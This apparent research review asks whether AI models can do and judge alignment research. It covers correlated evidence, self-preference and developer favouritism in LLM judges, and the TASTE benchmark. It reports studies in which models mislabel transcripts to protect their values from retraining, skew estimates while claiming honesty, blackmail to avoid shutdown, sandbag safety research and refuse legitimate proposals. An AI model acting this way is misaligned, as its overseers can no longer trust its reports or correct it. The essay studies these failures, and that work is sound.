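P(ten passes, if unsafe) = (0.8 × 0.4¹⁰) + (0.2 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0215 = 0.0216

Dividing 0.1074 by 0.0216 gives a ratio of about 5 to 1. The same person should now think there is a 17% chance the model is unsafe.

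More studies of the same kind cannot raise the ratio above 5. For *n* passes, it is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/2ⁿ)

As *n* grows, 0.8/2ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/0.2 = 5. More studies can't remove the 20% chance that an unsafe model passes them as easily as a safe one.

| Studies passed | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.3 |
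| 5 | 32 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.98 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5.00 |

An eleventh study of the same kind would raise this person's confidence that the model is safe from 83.28% to 83.31%. An equally accurate study that didn't depend on the assumption would raise it to 90.9%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the general rule that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but unsurprising if the claim is true. Dividing studies between separate assumptions therefore gives stronger evidence. Twenty studies that share one assumption give odds of 5 to 1, while two sets of ten with separate, equally doubtful assumptions give about 25 to 1.

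Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made a similar point about catastrophic risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the risk is just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Similarly, if the model is unsafe despite passing all ten studies, there is a 99.6% chance that the assumption was false.

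Agreement can count against a conclusion. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled a police line-up in which witnesses normally identify a guilty suspect about half the time, but in a badly run line-up 90% of them pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are badly run and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Beyond a certain point, each extra witness who agrees lowers the probability of guilt, because it becomes more likely that the line-up was badly run.

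This could happen with AI research if agents learned to produce studies that nearly always give favorable results. Suppose that when the shared assumption is false, any model passes each study with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8. The ratio then peaks at about 2.7 to 1 after four passes and falls to 1.7 to 1 after ten.

The main weakness of these calculations is that nobody knows how likely a shared assumption is to be false. If the chance were 1% instead of 20%, the limit would be 100 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. But practitioners are wary of putting numbers on such maps. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

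A cautious reader could trust AI-generated research less. Someone who treated any set of similar studies as evidence of no more than 5 to 1 would avoid false confidence in this example. But the second ten studies would then add almost nothing for that reader, and much of the speed expected from automation would be lost.

### Letting a model choose the key papers

A shorter reading list replaces trust in how someone combined the evidence with trust in how the agent selected it, as Bowkis and colleagues note. With three papers instead of 1,601, experts could read every line and list every assumption, but the three papers contain little evidence about how the agent selected them.

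Selection can mislead even when the studies share no assumptions. Suppose agents run 40 independent studies with the same pass rates as before, and a model picks ten clear passes for the safety team to read. If only ten studies had been run, ten passes would favour safety by 1,024 to 1. But an unsafe model would pass 16 of the 40 on average, and would pass at least ten about 98% of the time. The ten papers are therefore almost no evidence that the tested model is safe, although each is accurate. This could happen without any intent to mislead, because the selecting model might simply rank papers with clear positive results as more informative.

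The team could solve that problem by asking for the number of failed studies, but a missing topic is harder to ask about. If ten papers rest on one theory and an eleventh tests it, the eleventh is the most valuable to read. A model that takes the theory for granted might leave that paper out as a side issue.

Choosing which research to do requires the same judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues also list steering a body of research among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. If a model that treats the theory as correct also ranks the proposals, the eleventh study may never get funding. A safety team that later reads everything will then find ten studies in agreement and no sign that anything is missing. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having agents condense a body of research into a few new studies and testing how much information survives.

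### Human researchers share blind spots too

Critics can point out that human science has the same problem, and Bowkis and colleagues agree. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

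Models may even have learned some of their blind spots from people. Spiro compared the topics on which models and human forecasters overestimated the likelihood of events. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns were strongly correlated (0.87), but the comparison covered only five topics, so it is weak evidence.

The reply works against anyone who treats ten human studies as independent. If human researchers' shared assumption had a 10% chance of being false, the limit would be 10 to 1, which is twice as high as in the AI example but still far below 1,024. Most of the evidence is lost because the studies share an assumption at all. Replacing human researchers with AI agents makes this worse only if the agents share more assumptions, or ones that are more likely to be false. The forecasting results suggest that they might, but no comparable measurement exists for alignment research.

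The reply is not very reassuring about human review, though. If models have inherited human biases, human reviewers are poorly placed to notice the resulting mistakes because they share those biases. Reviewers would at least have a chance to disagree with mistakes that only models make.

### How far trial and error can help

Individual scientists are often wrong, but science makes progress because later work exposes their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for physics, where people can test most ideas, and think this correction works less well in psychology. They doubt it will work for alignment, drawing on Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*.

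Griffin describes a trade-off between feedback that is direct and feedback that is safe. Giving a new drug to patients is a direct test but may kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but may not predict its effect in the body. Developers of a trading AI can move gradually from safe to direct feedback by starting with pretend money and then risking real money. The direct test of whether a superintelligence is aligned is to deploy it. The safe alternative is to ask human judges whether the research looks good, but RLHF has already trained models to exploit that measure.

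There is good evidence that trial and error works on current systems. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes how several models from early 2025 cheated on tests or lied, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then added training data aimed at the blackmail, and its rate in the company's tests fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Whether this continues depends on how different each new system is from the last. One reader of Griffin's note replied that AI progress has been fast but continuous, which would let researchers apply lessons from each system to the next. Griffin treats this as an open disagreement. Leike calls the present "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Trial and error is therefore a good reply to the argument as long as people can recognise a failure and survive it. They probably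 can in most alignment experiments today, but may not be able to if they deploy a system that could do irreversible harm.

Leike also suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch accidents and careless mistakes, but it would not lift the limit of 5 to 1, because a replication normally makes the same assumptions as the original study.

### Breaking the problem into measurable parts

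Leike's main answer in *Alignment is not solved* is that much alignment research doesn't have to be a hard fuzzy task. Researchers can use performance gap recovered (PGR) to measure weak-to-strong supervision, and automated audits like Petri's to measure a commercial model's alignment. For other topics, they could write a marking guide, let agents try to score well on it, and rewrite it whenever the agents find a way to cheat.

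This works well for individual experiments, as the two studies of Claude agents showed. But measurable tasks still involve judgement calls. Bowkis and colleagues note that an agent auditing a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to build and how to read the resulting conversations. Leike calls auditing "very imperfect" but the best measure available, and reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025.

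Measurement helps least with the final assessment. Someone with ten accurate scores still doesn't know how far they depend on each other, or whether they will hold for a more capable system. Carlsmith, who is fairly hopeful about automating experimental work, agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual because someone has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith's cautious guess is that people can do enough of this themselves to reach an AI system that matches the best human alignment researchers. If so, the field could make a lot of progress through measurable research before anyone had to trust an agent's judgement on the rest.

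Leike adds that Anthropic's alignment researchers spend only a very small part of their time on decisions based on research taste, so leaving those decisions to people takes little time. They can still be important, since one of them may be whether to fund a study that tests what ten other studies assume.

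## The case that a model's own leanings would tilt its judgement

A language model can understand a research proposal and still score it wrongly if something other than merit affects the score. It might favour text it wrote, the company that developed it, or outcomes that protect its existing values. It might also avoid topics that its training taught it to refuse. None of these leanings requires scheming, but each would add a systematic error to the scores.

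### Favouring its own text

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own or similar text above equally good text by others. One likely cause is familiarity, since language models work by predicting text and a model can easily predict its own writing. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that models give higher scores to text they can predict more easily, and that they also favour text by closely related models. If AI agents write a growing share of alignment papers, a judge model from the same family as those agents could rank their papers too high, including weak critiques.

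The simplest test gives a model pairs of texts, one of its own and one by someone else, and counts how often it picks its own. Suppose Claude picks its own summary 75% of the time. That could be bias, or Claude's summaries could be better. If independent experts also pick Claude's summaries 70% of the time, only five percentage points are left to explain, compared with 25 if the experts pick them 50% of the time.

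Controlling for quality made a large difference in a January 2026 study of machine-learning conferences. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written, and called a text LLM-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. These were the average ratings at one conference, ICLR, in 2024 and 2025:

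| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews to papers both with and without LLM assistance, but the gap was 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers. This looks like favouritism, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for each paper's subject area.

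They then looked only at papers that had received both kinds of review and compared the two ratings of each paper. The gap shrank to about 0.10 points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.058). When they also divided the papers into four levels of quality, using a human review they had set aside, the difference was not significant at any level.

The explanation is that LLM-assisted reviews gave weak papers in general higher scores than human reviews did, and a larger share of the LLM-assisted papers were weak. Suppose an LLM reviewer gives every paper 6.5, while people give weak papers 4 and good papers 6. The LLM's scores are then 2.5 points higher than people's for weak papers and 0.5 points higher for good ones. If half of LLM-assisted papers are weak but only a quarter of human papers are, the LLM's scores will be 1.5 points higher on average for LLM-assisted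 papers and 1.0 point higher for human papers. This half-point gap appears even though the LLM gave every paper the same score.

Across Sharma and colleagues' full sample of ICLR 2025 submissions, reviews that GPT-4o wrote without human help scored LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other papers. The difference disappeared among accepted papers.

Most of the apparent favouritism therefore disappears after controlling for quality, though a small amount might remain. The comparison by quality level included only 333 LLM-assisted papers. A separate regression still showed favouritism of about half a point for papers of middling quality, but it is weaker evidence because it compared different papers with each other. The study also did not match each model's reviews with papers written by the same model, where self-preference should be strongest.

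### Going easy on its own actions

Another way to control for quality is to keep the work identical and change only who appears to have produced it. Khullar and colleagues did this with ten models, most of them from 2025. A model judged an action, such as a software change, either in a new conversation where a user presented it or in the conversation where the model had just produced it. They call the difference between the two judgements self-attribution bias.

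GPT-5 wrote fixes for software faults and rated whether they were correct. In a new conversation, it rated a working fix higher than a failed one in about 99% of pairs. When it wrote and rated each fix in a single answer, the share fell to 89%, mainly because it rated its failed fixes more generously. In another test, a model was five times more likely to approve code that hidden instructions had made unsafe. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself.

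Telling a model that it had written something usually changed its score by less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the work was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had produced the work. A developer who tests a judge on other people's work could therefore miss the problem. Giving the model more time to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

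An automated alignment researcher that runs an experiment and then rates how convincing the result is would be judging its own work in the same conversation where it produced it. Someone could easily avoid this by pasting the result into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. This would not remove any preference the model has for familiar text, because it would still find the text easy to predict.

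### Favouring its developer

Models learn during training which company made them, and the name alone can affect their judgement. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash that they were one chatbot or another, then had them rate job candidates and software products associated with different chatbots. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. Both models are old, but newer ones also favour their developers.

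In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They preregistered their analysis. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favorably than other companies' (p < 0.00001). The study found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

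The experiment measured how much models favour their own company, on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means that a model is entirely favourable about its own company and entirely unfavourable about the others. xAI's models scored 0.15. No usable model could score near 1, so the effect is larger than that number makes it look. Still, it took thousands of answers to detect, and someone reading one answer would be unlikely to notice it. The experiment did not establish whether the developers intended this behaviour, whether they caused it by accident, or whether it emerged as a form of misalignment.

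*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to literature synthesis. A user had an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of a better-paid but duller one at another. The user asked for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with a two-sentence summary of each, but did not ask for a recommendation. The researchers varied only the company names.

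When users were deciding whether to take a new job, one relevant paper made the job look better by arguing that employees can make dull work more meaningful. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also differed. On a scale where 100 means a summary argues strongly for taking the new job, they averaged 60 when Anthropic was making the offer and 53 when the user already worked there. All the Claude models tested favoured Anthropic in this way, while OpenAI's models showed no bias and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

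Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. Most of the other models did so less than 1% of the time. But users can't tell from such a warning which papers are missing.

Betley and colleagues also had AI agents pick the best of four answers to a question. One model had written all four answers, which the researchers randomly labelled with the names of four different models. An unbiased agent would pick each name 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and answers labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions, but not on proofs. Both agents also preferred the names of more capable models.

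The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers. A funder could hide applicants' names in the same way. But a proposal to study flaws in Claude has to name Claude, so the funder can't hide Claude's name from the judge.

A model's bias toward a company's research agenda is harder to distinguish from sound judgement than a bias toward the company's name. Anthropic has published a lot of work on models' internal computations. If Claude gave high scores to proposals in that area, it might be favouring Anthropic, repeating views common in its training data, or judging the proposals correctly. These experiments changed only names and identities, so they cannot distinguish between those explanations.

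Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies. They also say that many of the biases they found are small, but small biases matter more when few proposals can win. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a fund accepts the top 10%. If a judge marked down one small group of equally good proposals by 0.3 standard deviations, only 5.7% of that group would be accepted. The group would lose more than 40% of its grants, although a person comparing two scores might not notice anything wrong.

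### Protecting its present values

A judge might also choose a score because of what the score will cause. A model judging alignment research has an unusual reason to do this, because much of that research aims to change how models behave.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's research blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested this on a labelling task instead of research proposals. They took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved experiments meant to distress AI models, and others surveillance of citizens. A second model had to label whether Sonnet had followed its instructions. Sonnet had refused every time, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

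The researchers told the judge that its developer would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of all its responses, including invalid ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74.4%. One Claude judge reasoned that the correct label would push future models towards "blindly obeying operators".

Next, the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would discourage the behaviour. The transcripts and the correct answers stayed the same, but the error rate fell to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8. This is strong evidence that the expected consequence was changing the labels. When the researchers left out the consequence, Mythos Preview was still wrong 27.8% of the time, often because it treated an ethical refusal as obedience to some higher rule. Some of the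 original errors therefore probably came from unclear instructions.

A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced the Claude models' error rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%. In another version, which kept the original definition, the judges could decline. They usually declined, but several still gave wrong labels, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did so in 26.7% of cases. Since these judges could easily object openly, confusion about the format is a poor explanation for their errors.

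The effect also appeared in Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used to check their trained models. Lynch and colleagues asked the auditor to label the model it had just examined, and told it that a "non-compliant" label would lead to retraining. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 made no errors. None of the 30 runs produced a wrong label when the consequence was reversed. Chen and colleagues had used Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor and judge, but to measure bad behaviours such as deception, which Claude has less reason to defend.

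Many people would agree with Sonnet's refusals, but the judge's task was to report what had happened. A developer who receives a false label cannot consider the ethical objection behind it. The same problem would arise if a judge objected to a proposal for making models easier to retrain and gave it a low score without saying why.

Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the main experiment, between 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. However, the researchers had chosen transcripts about values Claude models often defend. A different test by Betley and colleagues shows that consequences can affect Gemini's answers, despite its low error rate in the main experiment.

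In one experiment, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause if it was not. In other runs, the causes were swapped. A model that ignored the donation would help the good cause half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 helped it about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. Gemini often admitted in its reasoning that it was aiming for the good cause. Claude models often wrote that they were giving an honest estimate while adjusting it until it reached the side that helped the good cause, so their reasoning could have misled a reader.

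In both experiments, the researchers told the model what its answer would cause. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that a model can think about such effects without being told. Højmark and Newman, of the safety lab Apollo Research, were reading transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. The model occasionally reasoned that its actions might become training material and make similar actions more likely in future models, even though the tests did not mention training.

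The goals GLM-5.3 was protecting seemed to be ones it thought its developers wanted, and it sometimes used this reasoning to justify behaving well. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to hide them until training ended. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably came from training that rewarded the model for working out how its tasks were scored. They did not test whether it affects how GLM-5.3 judges research. But a model reviewing grants would already know, without having to infer it, that its scores help decide which research happens.

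### Avoiding topics it refuses

AI companies train models to decline dangerous requests. Alignment researchers often have to discuss the same subjects, such as how a model might deceive its developers or how someone might get past its safeguards. A model used to judge research proposals could therefore refuse to score a legitimate one because it resembles a harmful request.

To test for this, a funder could give the judge two versions of the same proposal, one with alarming terms and one with neutral terms, then compare the scores and count any that are missing. Many could be missing. In the labelling experiment, under the stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases and Opus 4.6 gave none in 47.8%, mostly because they refused. Opus 4.8 almost always gave a label, and it was usually correct. These cases involved surveillance and distress in AI models, so they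 don't show how often a judge would refuse to score ordinary alignment proposals.

The effect of a model's refusal to score a proposal depends on how the funder handles missing scores. Suppose that 20 of 100 equally good proposals study dangerous behaviour, and the model refuses to score six of those 20. If the funder drops the six and makes 20 grants from the rest, research on dangerous behaviour will receive, on average, about three grants instead of four. A person could correct this by reading the six proposals, as long as the system reports them.

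Some refusals are harder to recognise. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude models sometimes claimed they couldn't do a harmful version of a task they could otherwise do. A funder who saw such an answer might blame a technical limitation and not look for a pattern across topics. Models instructed to underperform on safety research can also sometimes do so undetected.

### A test with matched research proposals

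These experiments used conference papers, software, news stories, career advice and compliance labels. A direct test of bias in alignment funding decisions would give a model matched proposals that differ only in whether the research would constrain the model or embarrass its developer.

Embarrassment is the easier of the two to test. Researchers could write a proposal to investigate whether Claude hides its mistakes, then make a second version that replaces "Claude" with "GPT" and changes nothing else. Models from several developers would score each version in a separate conversation, so that they never saw both together.

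A lower score for the Claude version would not be enough to show bias, since other researchers might already have studied Claude more thoroughly. Judges from companies with no stake in either version can provide a baseline. If *s*(*j*, *d*) is the average score that judge *j* gives to proposals about developer *d*, Claude's favouritism towards Anthropic would be:

[*s*(Claude, OpenAI) − *s*(Claude, Anthropic)] − [*s*(others, OpenAI) − *s*(others, Anthropic)]

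Suppose Claude gives the OpenAI version 6.8 and the Anthropic version 6.0, while Gemini and DeepSeek give them 6.8 and 6.5. Claude's gap is 0.8 points and the baseline gap is 0.3, so Claude appears to favour the OpenAI version by 0.5 points.

This method would not work as well for research that constrains models, because every judge might be biased against it. If Claude, GPT and Gemini all marked down a proposal for making AI systems easier to shut down, comparing their scores would not reveal a shared bias. Human experts would have to provide the baseline, although they disagree with each other and may have their own views about such research.

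To get around part of this problem, the researchers could tell the judge in half of the runs that its scores would decide which projects got money, and in the other half that the funder had already decided. If the judge marked down the constraining proposals only when told its scores mattered, that would suggest it was trying to affect the outcome. If it marked them down equally in both cases, it might sincerely think they were worse.

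The test would need about 200 matched pairs of proposals to have an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 0.3 points, if the difference between the two scores in a pair typically varied by 1.5 points. Researchers would also have to count refusals, since a judge that declined to score the most threatening proposals could look unbiased on the rest.

Scores would not reveal every kind of bias. In the career experiment, much of Claude's bias came from which papers it cited. Researchers could test for that by turning the matched proposals into short papers, adding one version of each to a database, and asking models to recommend and summarize papers on a related question. They could then compare how often models recommended each version and whether the summaries kept its main criticism.

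## Can models tell which safety research is worth doing?

An unbiased model could still fail to tell a promising research proposal from a weak one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this skill in AI safety research by having a model read two proposals and predict which one an experienced researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right for 60% of the pairs, while guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would be right for 77%.

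### How TASTE works

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the safety group Redwood Research had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, which runs four-month projects. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have motivated these proposals, such as what research would help when a system does well on tests of its defences but new kinds of attack still get through. Claude then wrote 80 proposals for each of the 45 questions the team settled on. A mostly automated process cut these to three per question, favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Claude wrote all 135 finalists, so self-preference should not favour one over another.

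Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then judged the proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then met in pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

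Baig and colleagues included a pair of proposals in the benchmark only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. For each pair, they used the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer.

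To estimate how well another researcher would do, the team used scores from the two people who had rated the same proposals but discussed them separately. Those scores gave the same winner 77% of the time. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

### The scores

The table shows some of the results. The overall figure averages runs with and without the motivating question. The other two columns cover only the runs where the model saw the question.

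| | All 92 pairs | 74 pairs from different questions | 18 pairs from the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% | 76% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% |

A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. Only Fable 5 scored outside that range, and only just. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, so Fable 5's overall score is weak evidence of skill. Its 69% on pairs from different questions would be harder to reach by luck. It also improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort reasoning, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

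The size of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also uncertain, because four proposals appeared ten times each. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. Most of the other models trailed the researchers by much more.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that a fairer comparison would be with "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage". Another reader thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough basis for their judgements, since people spent about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 reasoned briefly and could not search the web.

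The published scores stop at Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, so they do not cover stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Sensitivity to order and to the question

Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' answers. The least consistent model, Qwen3.7-Max, shifted its stated probability by 25 percentage points on average, enough to turn a 60% preference for one proposal into a 65% preference for the other. Much of this shift was random, since Qwen's answer still moved by 16 points when the researchers repeated a comparison in the same order. Fable 5's answer moved by only four points in either case.

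Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, so a simple preference for whichever came first cannot explain the low scores. The models most sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate. If a funder asked such a model only once, both the model's inaccuracy and the order of the proposals would affect the answer.

Showing judges the motivating question caused a larger problem. Models rewarded proposals for answering it, even though the instructions said that every proposal did so well enough and that judges should look at the content instead. Fable 5 classified 42% of the models' explanations for same-question pairs as resting mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage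 points. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 31% to 47%, still no better than guessing.

With only 18 same-question pairs, each pair changes a model's score by more than five percentage points, so no single model's score means much. But nearly all the models did worse on these pairs, and the comparisons resemble a real funding call, where every applicant responds to the same text. It is fair to reward fit with the call, but a model that rewards it too much will rank a proposal that restates the call above one with a better question.

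### What the models valued

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable (easier for a two-person team to finish) and which was more novel. They then compared these ratings with the models' and the researchers' choices.

| Model's rating | Correlation with the model's own choice | Correlation with the researchers' choice |
|---|---|---|
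| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly chose the proposal they rated as more important, but these ratings were only weakly related to the researchers' choices. The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as more novel. Both groups tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as harder to finish.

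The models could therefore detect something that the researchers cared about, but did not use it when choosing. If the novelty ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a model that always picked the proposal it rated as more novel would agree with the researchers about 65% to 72% of the time, which is better than any model's score in the main test. This rule would need to be tested on new proposals, because it is easy to find a rule that fits 92 answers after seeing them.

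Ignoring novelty could change which projects a fund supports. Suppose a fund receives 100 proposals, half in new directions and half in familiar ones, and can pay for ten. If researchers score the new ones 0.8 standard deviations higher on average, they will choose about eight new projects and two familiar ones. A model that gives no weight to novelty will choose about five of each, so about three of the ten grants move to familiar topics even though the model doesn't penalize new ideas. The effect might be smaller with real proposals, because TASTE kept only clear preferences, which probably overstates how much the researchers prefer novelty.

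Telling the model to reward novelty might not solve the problem. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that small changes in wording greatly changed how accurately models judged novelty. Letting the models search the literature or reason for longer helped only a little. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions written by models with questions from real papers. LLM judges strongly favoured the models' questions as more novel, while experts in the field preferred the ones from the papers. TASTE could not reveal this problem because a model wrote all its proposals, but a fund that receives proposals from both models and people could easily run into it.

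### How much researchers disagree

The 77% figure overstates how much the researchers agreed. Before discussion, two researchers who each had a preference between two proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, so replacing one researcher with another would reverse the decision on an ordinary pair almost half the time. Yusuf's grant reviewers agreed about 58% of the time.

Judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of outside researchers 59% of the time before discussion and 68% after. Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion and confidence ratings together produce better data, but the evidence that discussion helps is weak. The nine-point rise could be chance, because it is based on only 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49%. Researchers were strongly confident in only about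 a fifth of the comparisons.

An informal trial had a similar result. In December 2025, the team's three members, who all work on AI safety, chose the two best of 40 proposals that an AI system had written. One member read all 40 and shortlisted three, and the others picked two of those. The team entered both in the selection for Anthropic's fellowship without revealing that an AI had written them. The selectors did not notice, but they ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

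The team recorded the discussions in the main study, and Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
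| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Just under a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear text or missing knowledge. A model could help with these by pointing out an overlooked sentence or an earlier paper, without ranking anything. Extra information would not settle disagreements about how much weight to give different qualities. In one discussion, two researchers considered a plan to check whether jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards, leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step, while the other thought it too obvious and preferred a different proposal. They understood each other's reasons but kept their original rankings.

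### What counts as a correct answer

Whether a technique will work on larger models has a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet, but there may be no right answer to how much weight novelty should get relative to importance. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, the philosopher Dung considers it obvious that values affect the choice of topics in every science, and argues that they affect alignment research especially deeply because its findings are uncertain, bear directly on social decisions and use terms such as "harmless" that contain value judgements. Two people could rank the same proposals differently, without either being mistaken, if one mainly fears that AI systems will escape human control and the other mainly fears that people will misuse them.

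In TASTE, an answer is correct if it matches the judgement of a single confident researcher. One of the ten researchers supplied 38 of the 92 answers. All ten came through two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the research centre Constellation, and they were asked to judge as if choosing projects for Anthropic's fellows. A model with good judgement but different priorities could score badly. Training a model on these answers would teach it the researchers' values without anyone having to state or defend them. Dung, by contrast, wants such values stated openly so that outsiders and the public can criticise them.

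The main test also asked models to predict what a particular researcher had thought. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgement instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. A funder would probably want the model's own judgement, so Opus 5's score on the main test may understate its usefulness.

Debatable answers do not fully explain the low scores. On the 63 pairs where most of the outside researchers agreed with the official answer, Fable 5 scored 64% and Kimi K3 scored 57%, about the same as on the whole benchmark.

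TASTE also covers a narrow range of research. All 50 of its proposals are for short experimental projects, and none are theoretical. Only eight received a 4 or 5, so TASTE mostly measures whether a model can tell a weak idea from a decent one, and provides little evidence of whether it would recognise an outstanding one.

### Choosing a problem and choosing an experiment

Other benchmarks compare a model's choices with what happened later instead of with an expert's opinion. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. It measured how closely the proposals matched papers published in those areas in 2026, and used how closely those papers matched each other as a human baseline. The models reached about 26% of that baseline for the earlier work they cited and 18% for their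 ideas. They identified the problems that researchers went on to study much more often than the specific methods those researchers used.

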